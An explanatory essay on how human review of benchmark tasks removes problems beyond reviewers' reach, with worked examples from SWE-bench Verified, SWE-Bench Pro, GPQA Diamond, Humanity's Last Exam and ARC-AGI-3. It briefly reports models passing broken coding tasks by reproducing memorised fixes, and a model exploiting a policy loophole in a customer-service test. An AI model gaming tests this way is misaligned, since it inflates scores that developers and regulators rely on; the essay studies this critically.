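# How human validation limits the measurement of beyond-human AI capability

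## How tests of AI are validated and what validation can leave out

Researchers compare AI systems by giving them the same set of problems, known as a benchmark, and counting how many each system gets right. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and governments consult them when deciding which systems need stronger safeguards. The scores mean little if the problems are faulty, so people who build a benchmark usually ask others to review the problems, and they drop any that the reviewers find unfair or cannot solve.

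Human validation works well when the AI system is weaker than its reviewers. It works less well once the system is stronger, because a valid problem that no person can solve looks much like a faulty one to reviewers. If they discard both, the benchmark loses the problems on which a system could show beyond-human ability, and scores stop rising at roughly human level. The size of this effect, and whether designers can avoid it, depend on how they build the test.

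### The parts of a test and the people behind them

A benchmark is made up of tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as "a single test with defined inputs and success criteria". The inputs may be one question or a whole working environment, such as a folder of program code that contains a fault. A grader applies the success criteria. It may compare the response with the answer stored in an answer key, run a program to check whether the repaired code works, or pass the response to a person or another AI model to judge.

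People shape an AI test at three points. First, they write the tasks and so set their difficulty. Esposito and Zhang (2026) observe in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that designers pick items that are clearly answerable and whose answers somebody can verify, rather than sampling at random from everything one might ask. Second, people supply the answers, either by working them out or by taking them from records such as doctors' diagnoses. Third, people certify that the tasks are fair. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a response, and also asks of those experts, "Could they pass the task themselves? If not, the task needs refinement." The software benchmark SWE-bench Verified came from applying a solvability filter, a rule that keeps a task only if people solve it or judge that it can fairly be solved.

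Test designers have good reason to be strict about validation. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so their results could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%, which shows that most of its apparent weakness came from the test and the software around it.

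### What counts as superhuman

A system is superhuman at a specified kind of work if it does that work better than the best people, given stated time and resources for each side. Writers on AI define the threshold differently. Morris and colleagues' "Levels of AGI" scheme, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), places systems that outperform 100% of humans at the top level, which the chess program Stockfish reaches within its narrow field. The researcher David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, reserves "superhuman" for systems far better than the top humans.

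A claim that AI has reached or surpassed human level rests on a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and that baseline depends on who took part. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) attribute some of the contradictory headlines about "human-level" AI to the choice of participants, since researchers often recruit whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, they put domain experts at about 70% on average and the leading models at 85 to 88%. The models clearly outperform the average expert, but these averages don't show how they compare with the best one.

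The length of a test can determine whether models or people come out ahead. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rated multi-day runs of two models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 4.8, on the same scale as the records of human contestants. The models improved most early on and then levelled off. The people kept improving over the following days, and the ten best eventually overtook both models.

Human baselines also depend on the time and tools people are given. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biological skills that bear on biosecurity, gave people at most five hours per challenge and allowed them to use the internet but not AI. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, people had eight hours and could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting test results, warns that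 a poorly supported or poorly motivated group yields an artificially low baseline, and requires developers to state how long people had and what they could use.

A definition of superintelligence that compares AI with humans can fail if it doesn't specify which tools the humans may use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that people could in principle match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it. They therefore define general superintelligence relative to tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010.

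Benchmark reviewers are competent people with limited time for each task. A filter that keeps only the problems they can solve will also remove some that the best specialist could solve in a month. In practice, the problems treated as "beyond human reach" are the ones the reviewers could not solve.

### Manheim's chess example

Manheim asks readers to imagine measuring the progress of chess programs in 1970. Mac Hack VI, a program of the time, wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. The natural method is to have grandmasters judge whether the program finds the best move in a position, or at least avoids a blunder. Manheim argues that this would have worked for decades and ranked the programs in more or less the right order. It would have begun to fail in the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred no longer always won. Ten years later, every engine was stronger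 than the best human players, and the grandmasters' judgments would have been meaningless as a measure.

Marks of this kind measure agreement with grandmasters. While a program is weaker than they are, it agrees with them more as it improves. Once it is stronger, some of its disagreements are improvements, but those are still marked as errors, so its score could fall even as it gets stronger.

Chess avoids this problem because engines can be ranked by the results of their games against one another, without people having to mark their play. Manheim says we know from these results that programs stayed fairly close to the best grandmasters for about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, and only then became far stronger. From playing against an engine alone, a grandmaster could not necessarily have told whether it was slightly or vastly better.

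In most work, there is no opponent an AI system could beat to show that it exceeds human ability. Manheim gives the medical example of a system that detects cancer on a scan where no doctor can see any. If the answer key consists of doctors' readings, the system scores worse than a doctor would. The mistake in the key may be discovered a year later, when the patient develops a tumour that doctors can diagnose, but only if somebody goes back to compare. Treatment recommendations are even harder to validate. If a recommendation contradicts accepted practice, the doctor will reject it and the patient will never take the medicine, so there will be no outcome to show who was right.

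These cases are hypothetical and apply only to tests that use people's answers as the standard. Anthropic has reported a small real case. While handling a flight booking on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and solved the customer's problem in a way the designers had not foreseen. The grader marked this as a failure, though Anthropic considers the solution better than the one the test called for. Here, people saw that the answer was good as soon as they looked at it, which Manheim's doctor could not do.

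### A filter in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how a solvability filter changes a test. Designers collect 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 600 are sound and within human reach, 100 are sound but beyond it, and 300 are broken. For simplicity, assume that no response can pass a broken task. The reviewers are competent but make some mistakes, and they seldom approve tasks they cannot solve.

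| Kind of task | Candidates | Share that reviewers keep | Tasks in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, within human reach | 600 | 90% | 540 |
| Sound, beyond human reach | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Broken | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 565 |

Validation succeeded by the designers' own standard, reducing the share of broken tasks from 30% among the candidates to less than 3% in the benchmark.

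Suppose two models take the benchmark. One solves every sound task within human reach and nothing else, while the other solves every sound task. On the unfiltered candidates, they would have scored 60% and 70%. On the benchmark, the human-range model passes 540 of 565 tasks (95.6%) and the stronger model passes 550 (97.3%), so filtering has cut the gap from ten percentage points to less than two. If the reviewers had also rejected the remaining ten tasks beyond human reach, both models would have passed 540 of 555, or 97.3%. A score of 97.3% can therefore come from a model that has gone well beyond human ability or, on a slightly different version of the test, from one that has not.

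The filter also makes a failure more likely to reflect a real limit of the model. Before filtering, the human-range model fails 400 tasks, of which 100 (25%) are sound. After filtering, it fails 25, of which 10 (40%) are sound. Someone reviewing the failures will therefore waste less time on faulty wording. But the number of tasks that can reveal greater ability has dropped from 100 to 10. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a selection effect. The tasks that the designers kept differ systematically from the ones they dropped, so the score describes performance on the kept tasks and gives little information about the rest.

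Anthropic says that when the most capable models fail a task on every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. In the invented pool, this rule of thumb is right three times out of four, since 300 of the 400 tasks that the human-range model fails are broken. Anthropic sensibly advises double-checking such tasks. But if the check amounts to asking a person to solve the task, the other 100, which are not broken, will also fail it.

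This result depends on the assumption that reviewers recognise 10% of the sound tasks that lie beyond them. If they could recognise half, 50 of those tasks would survive and the two models would score 89.3% and 97.5%, a clear difference. The real rate must vary between benchmarks, and it depends on whether reviewers can certify a task without solving it.

### Why easy tasks carry little information

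The example treats each task as either solvable or not for a given model. In reality a model passes the same task on some attempts and fails it on others. Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and university examinations, deals with this by placing the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the task on one scale. Its simplest version, as *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) explains, is the Rasch model, which estimates only those two quantities. The probability P that a test-taker passes a task is

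P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a pass, P, is 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a pass by about 2.7, so P is 73% at one unit above the difficulty, 98.2% at four units and 99.3% at five. The first unit above the difficulty therefore adds 23 percentage points to the expected score, while the fifth adds about one.

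Statisticians describe this in terms of information, which measures how precisely a result indicates the ability behind it. In the Rasch model, the information from one task is P(1−P), where P is the probability of success, so a predictable result adds little. When ability matches difficulty, the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When a model's ability is four units above the task's difficulty, it is about 0.018. The information from a whole test is the sum over its tasks, as *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of that sum. A hundred well-matched tasks give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same precision with tasks four units too easy takes about 1,400 tasks, or 14 times as many.

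The curve is symmetrical, so tasks four units too hard are as uninformative as tasks four units too easy. The useful problems in a benchmark are those near the ability of the models being compared, so adding impossible ones achieves nothing.

Real tests do not fit the Rasch model exactly, so the factor of 14 should serve only as an illustration. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted models of this family to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The Rasch model assumes that every task separates strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, but this was false on all eight benchmarks, and sharpness varied roughly tenfold within each. The researchers therefore use a version that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a second number, the discrimination a, which changes the information to a²P(1−P).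 Sharper tasks still provide little information about test-takers for whom they are far too easy. Raising a from 1 to 2 increases information from 0.25 to 1 when ability equals difficulty, but reduces it from 0.018 to about 0.001 when the two are four units apart.

Broken tasks make it even harder to measure the strongest models. A model whose ability is four units above the tasks' difficulty should fail only 1.8% of sound tasks, but 2.7% of all tasks in the invented example's filtered benchmark are broken. More of the model's failures would then come from broken tasks than from its own limits, and a ranking of the best models could easily reflect which of them happened to guess answers that a faulty grader would accept.

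Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the leading models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, and it also reports the best evidence that saturated tests are still useful. Its experiment kept only tasks that models had solved, and found that records of how a model reached its answers could predict its ability on harder tasks. When an AI judge compared these records in pairs, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from scores alone. The method was less reliable when a new kind of model appeared. Judges working with models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Checking the predictions also required harder tasks with trusted marking, which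 run out at the highest levels of ability.

Response patterns can also help find faulty tasks without requiring a person to solve them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the Rasch model's implication that success on any one task should correlate with success on the others. A task on which strong models do worse than weak ones breaks this pattern and should be checked, since its answer key may be wrong. The method needs some models to pass and some to fail, so it cannot distinguish a very hard task from a broken one if no model has yet solved it.

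### Solving, checking and three ceilings

Reviewers can often recognise a correct answer that they could not have produced, which could let them keep more of the very hard tasks. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Anthropic cites BrowseComp, a benchmark of obscure facts scattered across the web, as designed to be hard to solve and easy to verify. Proofs are the most powerful case, because a reader can follow each step without having been able to think of it, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Manheim therefore expects superhuman ability in mathematics to be visible when it comes. Current systems have produced a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in the formal language Lean, according to Genewein and colleagues.

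An answer is easier to check when it includes something, such as a factor or a chain of steps, that a reviewer can inspect quickly instead of repeating a long search. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds on this idea, proposing that people may be able to verify one local claim within an answer even when the whole answer is beyond them. It also cautions against using the approach in fields where answers don't include such checkable evidence. A recommended treatment doesn't include any, and neither does a chess move considered by itself. Some properties of an answer can also be much harder to check than others. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route is 900 kilometres long, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take as much work as the original search. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) suggests that checking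 proofs may draw on a different ability from writing them. If so, a reviewer's failure to solve a task is weak evidence about whether that reviewer could check an answer to it.

A test can therefore stop registering progress for three separate reasons, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

A test may have no hard tasks. Every problem is then well below the models' ability, and P(1−P) is close to zero throughout. This is ordinary saturation, and adding harder problems fixes it. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing such problems rises steeply as models improve, because few experts can write them. In their model, a task's difficulty rises with the quality of the expert who writes it, which would mean that no task could be harder than the best available expert can make it. That seems too pessimistic for some fields, because people often pose questions they cannot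 answer. Mathematicians have kept lists of such questions for centuries.

A test may have **no trusted answers**. Its problems are hard enough, but nobody knows the correct answers, or people record wrong ones, as with the scan on which doctors see nothing. Harder problems make this worse. A test doesn't need trusted answers in advance if responses can be checked directly. For example, a grader can check proposed factors of a large number by multiplying them.

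A test may also have **no trusted marking**, meaning that nobody can say whether a response is good. Chess programs never had this problem because the result of a game does not depend on what grandmasters think of the moves. Advice, plans and much research have no such result, or it comes years later. Automating the marking does not by itself help. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, speaks for government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. It warns that automation draws designers towards what a machine can score, at the expense of what they set out to measure. It also tells evaluators to validate automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sound practice for work that people can judge, but for work they cannot judge, it shows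 only that the machine agrees with people, not that the scores are right.

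## SWE-bench Verified and the removal of tasks reviewers called unfair

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming work. In 2024, OpenAI had developers review some of its tasks and discarded about two thirds of those reviewed. OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings, so outsiders can estimate how this filtering affected the hardest tasks. Later audits show how many broken tasks the review missed.

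### From a fixed bug to a hidden test

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its tasks from the history of 12 popular open-source Python projects. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, a user reports a fault or asks for a feature by opening an "issue". Somebody then proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers merge it if they are satisfied. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and required at least one to go from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

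In each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. Once the task exists, grading requires no human judgment. To pass, the edit must satisfy the tests that the original fix made pass, and it must not break the tests that passed both before and after that fix.

Programmers wrote these tests to confirm one particular fix. Another fix may solve the user's problem and still fail because a test looks for a function name or error message that the original programmer happened to choose. *SWT-Bench* (2024) reports that in 311 of the 2,294 tasks, even the original fix produced errors or did not reliably pass its tests.

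Every SWE-bench task comes from a fix that somebody made, so the benchmark contains nothing beyond human ability. Filtering it can still remove some of the hardest problems within human ability, which matter most as models approach that level.

### The 2024 filter

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers experienced in Python reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. They read the issue, the original fix and the tests, then rated how clear the issue was and how fair the tests were from 0 to 3, but did not have to solve the task themselves. They were not necessarily experts in the project, though they had time to get to know its code.

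For the fairness of the tests, OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* define the levels as follows:

- 0: the tests accept every possible solution.
- 1: they accept most correct solutions but may miss some unusual ones.
- 2: they may miss "perfectly reasonable solutions".
- 3: they are too narrow or too broad, or look for something other than what the issue is about.

Ratings of 2 and 3 counted as serious. OpenAI took the worst of the three reviewers' ratings, so one serious rating on either question was enough to remove a task. Reviewers could also remove a task by reporting another major problem.

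Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Some tasks had both problems and some had others, and the filter removed 68.3% of the 1,699 tasks in total, or about 1,160. OpenAI called the filter "likely to be overzealous" but accepted this because it gave more confidence in the remaining tasks.

One of the removed tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. A programmer could reasonably make the option work or delete it, but the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the option is deprecated, in exact words that include two version numbers. The maintainers chose that wording in a discussion of the fix that the model is not shown. The reviewers were right to reject this task, since greater programming ability would not help anyone guess the wording.

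Because one serious rating is enough to remove a task, the filter discards some sound tasks even when reviewers are careful. Suppose each of the three reviewers wrongly gives a sound task a serious rating 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three then approve it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, so the filter discards 27% of the sound tasks. If each reviewer errs 20% of the time, the filter discards 49%.

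### How many long tasks survived

The reviewers also estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. They estimated that 77.8% of the tasks would take under an hour. The final benchmark of 500 contains 45 of the roughly 377 longer tasks, which made up the other 22.2%. OpenAI says it included as many long tasks as possible and filled the remaining places at random, so those 45 should be all the long tasks that passed the filter.

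The filter kept 45 of the 377 long tasks, or about 12%. It kept about 539 tasks in total, so about 494 of them were short. That is about 37% of the original 1,322 short tasks.

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) reports the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks in each of the four time bands, for comparison with its own tasks, and these shares allow a finer calculation. OpenAI left out about 39 short tasks at random to reach a round 500, so the numbers of short tasks that passed must be multiplied by 494 / 455.

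| Estimated time | Tasks reviewed | In the final 500 | Passed the filter (estimate) | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 416 | 194 | 211 | 51% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 906 | 261 | 283 | 31% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 330 | 42 | 42 | 13% |
| Over 4 hours | 48 | 3 | 3 | 6% |

The calculation assumes that OpenAI kept every long task that had passed, and that the random draw removed the same proportion of tasks from both short bands. If OpenAI left out some long tasks that had passed, the true survival rate for long tasks was higher than 12%. The published figures agree closely. The shares in *SWE-bench Multimodal* give 45 long tasks, which matches OpenAI's count, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* also counts three tasks of over four hours. OpenAI gives 196 tasks for the shortest band and the shares imply 194, which makes no practical difference.

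The time estimates have had little checking. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed people on only six of the tasks. Two of those were estimated to take one to four hours, and both took two to three.

Tasks survived review less often at every step up in length, for two plausible reasons. Reviewers may have been less willing to vouch for tasks they found hard to follow, or long tasks may be broken more often because a larger change involves more arbitrary choices for a test to depend on. Vague wording could also have made a task look long, but OpenAI tried to prevent this by telling reviewers to estimate the time as if an unclear issue had been clarified. The survival rates alone cannot show how much each reason contributed.

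### OpenAI's evidence that the removed tasks were impossible

OpenAI anticipated the objection that it had merely made the benchmark easier. Its model GPT-4o scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, both times with the best open-source scaffold, the software that lets a model search and edit files. OpenAI accepted that a shift towards shorter tasks might explain part of the rise, so it also compared scores within each time band, averaged over several scaffolds.

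With SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within each band. If the filter had only changed the mix of short and long tasks, those scores would have stayed the same. This is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its designers made easier on purpose. OpenAI takes the rise on SWE-bench Verified as a sign that the filter removed impossible tasks from every band, as intended.

This is good evidence that many of the removed tasks were broken. It doesn't show that nearly all of them were, because discarding the hardest sound tasks within a band would also raise the scores. The second band runs from 15 minutes to an hour, so tasks within it can vary considerably in difficulty.

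GPT-4o's pass rate on the removed tasks can also be estimated from the two overall scores. If it passed 33.2% of the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, those account for about 10.5 points of its original 16%. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed 68.3%, which implies a pass rate of about 8% on those tasks. This estimate is rough because the two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks and OpenAI had changed the testing software in between. Still, a pass rate about a quarter of that on the kept tasks fits the view that most of the removed tasks were broken, though some could apparently be passed. A pass doesn't prove that a task was sound, since weak tests may have accepted a wrong fix.

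The evidence for OpenAI's argument is thinnest for the longest tasks, where it is most needed because the filter removed the largest share of them. OpenAI says the rise is clearest in the two easiest bands, which have the most tasks. The filter removed 94% of the tasks in the top band, leaving three, so a single run can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% on it. It removed 87% of the tasks in the band below, leaving 42. At a pass rate of 10%, the standard error for that band is 4.6 percentage points, enough to hide a rise from 5% to 10%.

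As a separate check, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, asked two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether a task's tests demand anything that the issue leaves open. They gave the models the issue and the tests but not the reviewers' ratings, and counted a task as flagged only when both models agreed. The models flagged 65 of the 67 removed tasks whose tests all three human reviewers had called unfair, so those removals look right. But only 112 tasks met the researchers' conditions for a clear case, about a tenth of everything the filter removed. The check does not cover tasks removed because of a single reviewer's doubt, where a mistake is most likely.

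### What the filter left in

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they reported. The reviewers found 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

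The tests for 49 of the 82 tasks require details of one particular fix. For example, a user of the code checker pylint asked for its diagrams to show type information. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails. The tests for another 26 tasks check for behaviour that the issue does not mention. One of these tasks describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover them all. The remaining seven tasks have other problems.

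These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. That is a lower bound on the share of broken tasks, because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. In the invented example of a filter given earlier, less than 3% of the kept tasks were broken. The research organisation Epoch AI had been confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were problematic, largely because three people had reviewed each one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

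The audit also shows that little of the benchmark could still measure progress. At most 56 of the 138 tasks were sound, so no more than 11% of the benchmark was both fair and hard enough for o3 to fail at least some of the time. A stronger model could do better on those 56, but the 82 broken tasks would affect its score more. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would have scored at most 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

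Scores can exceed that limit because a model can pass some broken tasks by reproducing the original fix from its training data. The projects are public, and the audit found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of tasks or their solutions from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

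Aggarwal and Hu later ran their two AI judges on all 500 tasks and flagged 117 (23%) for over-strict tests. They flagged 13% of tasks that take under 15 minutes, 25% of those that take 15 minutes to an hour, and 58% of longer ones. This supports the second explanation for why fewer long tasks survived review, which is that they are broken more often. If most of the long tasks that satisfied three reviewers still have over-strict tests, the long tasks that were rejected were probably no better.

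Aggarwal and Hu also tested these verdicts by running code. They collected 2,186 failed solutions to the flagged tasks, submitted by the 30 highest-scoring systems, and had an AI model loosen only the disputed requirements. 61% of these solutions passed the loosened tests. Some of that gain comes from making the tests weaker. When the same model was forced to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks also passed. Counting every newly passing solution as correct would raise the leading scores by up to 12 percentage points and change the rank of 28 of the 30 systems. They treat this as an upper bound, since a solution may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

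The 2024 reviewers paid less attention to tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's instructions asked them in detail whether the tests might reject a correct solution, but covered the possibility of accepting a wrong one only through a general question about other problems. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose stronger tests rejected about 20% of the solutions from the top 30 systems that the original tests had accepted.

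### SWE-Bench Pro and the score of 80.3%

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead repairs unclear tasks. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 projects, 731 of them public. It excludes small changes, and the average reference solution edits 107 lines of code in four files. Human writers rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If a test looks for an exact message, for example, the requirements give the message. Where necessary, the writers also supplied the names of the functions that the tests expect. According to the paper's conference summary, a professional engineer reviewed every problem and confirmed that it was solvable.

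Adding requirements and function names makes it possible to keep long tasks that a filter would probably have thrown away. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with this information and 8.4% without it, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with it and 8.2% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. However, with the added information, the model no longer has to work out what the user needs, which is part of the difficulty of real programming.

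The repairs left too many faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated first pass picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading the models' attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the whole set). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI put the true share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the same tasks for over-strict tests alone, although Aggarwal and Hu had no known-good SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which to measure false alarms.

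The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in the eight months before the audit. A score that high is possible only if some of the broken tasks can be passed.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Highest possible score without passing a broken task | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks that a model scoring 80.3% must have passed | at least 56 | at least 105 |

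A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 28% of the broken tasks by the agents' count, or 42% by the engineers' count, even if it solved every sound one.

Lenient tests explain part of this, since they pass incomplete fixes. The engineers named lenient tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the agents in 4.1%, about 30. Even if a model passed all of these, it would still have to pass some of the tasks that reviewers had marked as broken mainly for other reasons. A capable model may guess an unstated detail because it knows the habits of a project's programmers, or it may remember the fix. Deng and colleagues tried to prevent contamination by choosing public projects whose licences discourage commercial use in training. However, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*,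 points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published scores on this benchmark with footnotes about signs of memorisation.

The 80.3% is therefore hard to interpret. It includes passes that did not require a correct solution, and some of the failures may have been correct solutions that the tests rejected. A score on the sound tasks alone would be more useful, but Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't calculate one.

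### Too much and too little

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified often disagreed. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.41 on whether the tests were fair and under 0.25 on whether the issues were clear, both below the usual minimum of about 0.67 for reliable ratings. The researchers then rated 840 tasks from another collection on OpenAI's scale. This took seven people seven weeks, and their agreement never reached that minimum either. They agreed least about the tests for a project whose subject they did not know well.

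When reviewers disagree this much, a rule that removes a task on one serious rating will remove many that the other two reviewers found acceptable, and some of those must have been sound. The filter also let broken tasks into the final 500. All three reviewers had accepted each of these, so a stricter vote would not have caught them. To notice that a test is too narrow, a reviewer has to imagine a correct fix different from the one shown. By the time of the 2026 audits, capable models had produced many such fixes, so the auditors could examine the ones that failed.

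By a rough estimate, at most about 140 of the roughly 332 long tasks the filter removed were sound. This assumes that the removed tasks were broken at least as often as the long tasks it kept, 58% of which Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged. The true number could be much smaller, since the 58% comes from only 45 tasks and leaves out faults other than over-strict tests.

Human validation therefore removed some fair tasks and kept some unfair ones, and both errors were worst among the long tasks. Only about 19 of the 377 long tasks passed both the human review and the later check for over-strict tests. That is too few to measure how well a model handles long programming work, even work that people have already done.

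## Exams that depend on human answers

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified judged tasks without having to solve them, but exam designers usually accept a question only after somebody has produced the answer. The exams GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 have different rules about who must succeed on a question and who must fail before it is included, and those rules determine what a high score can mean.

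### Three rules for admitting a question

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A specialist wrote each question, and two other experts in the field then tried to answer it. The designers kept a question only if both experts got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. They also required at least two out of three non-experts to get it wrong. The non-experts were skilled people from other fields who could search the web and spent more than 35 minutes per question on average.

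Because the rule allows for mistakes, an expert can help certify a question without having solved it. Across all the questions the designers collected, the experts gave the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the expert recognised the right answer afterwards and explained the mistake, which raises agreement to 74%. But the rule still drops any question that neither expert solves. If each expert has a 30% chance of solving a sound question, both fail 49% of the time, so the rule discards at least about half of such questions.

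Humanity's Last Exam reverses the filter by requiring AI models to fail. The University of Sydney (2026) describes it as 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts, including one on the number of paired tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected a question with an exact answer if any model they tested got it right. They allowed one correct model on multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer. Each question's author had to know the answer, and expert reviewers then looked at the remaining questions. The rules did not require reviewers to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

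This filter keeps the exam hard for models, but it also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps the remaining 180 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 100 faulty ones, because models rarely match a wrong answer, so the share of faulty questions rises from 10% to about a third. A solvability filter has the opposite effect, because people working independently seldom arrive at the same wrong answer as the key.

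ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, called environments, rather than written questions. Each is played on a grid of coloured cells, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the test, says that ten members of the public tried each game, and that at least two had to complete every level independently on their first encounter with it. If fewer did, the game went back to its developer. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation revised or excluded games that people found too difficult.

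| Exam | Who had to succeed | Who had to fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | The writer and two other experts, one of whom could make an evident mistake | At least two of three non-experts |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The question's author | The AI models tested at the time |
| ARC-AGI-3 | At least two of ten members of the public | A program making random moves, after the introductory level |

### What a system better than the authors could show

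A system can surpass the people who created an exam by knowing more subjects than any one of them, or by answering questions that none of them can answer. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam can show only the first of these.

Romero and colleagues report that domain experts average about 70% on GPQA Diamond. As of September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. However, for each question, at least one person besides its writer had already found the answer, so a perfect score would show that a system knows what specialists in many fields know between them. The score would be the same whether the system was slightly better than those specialists or far better.

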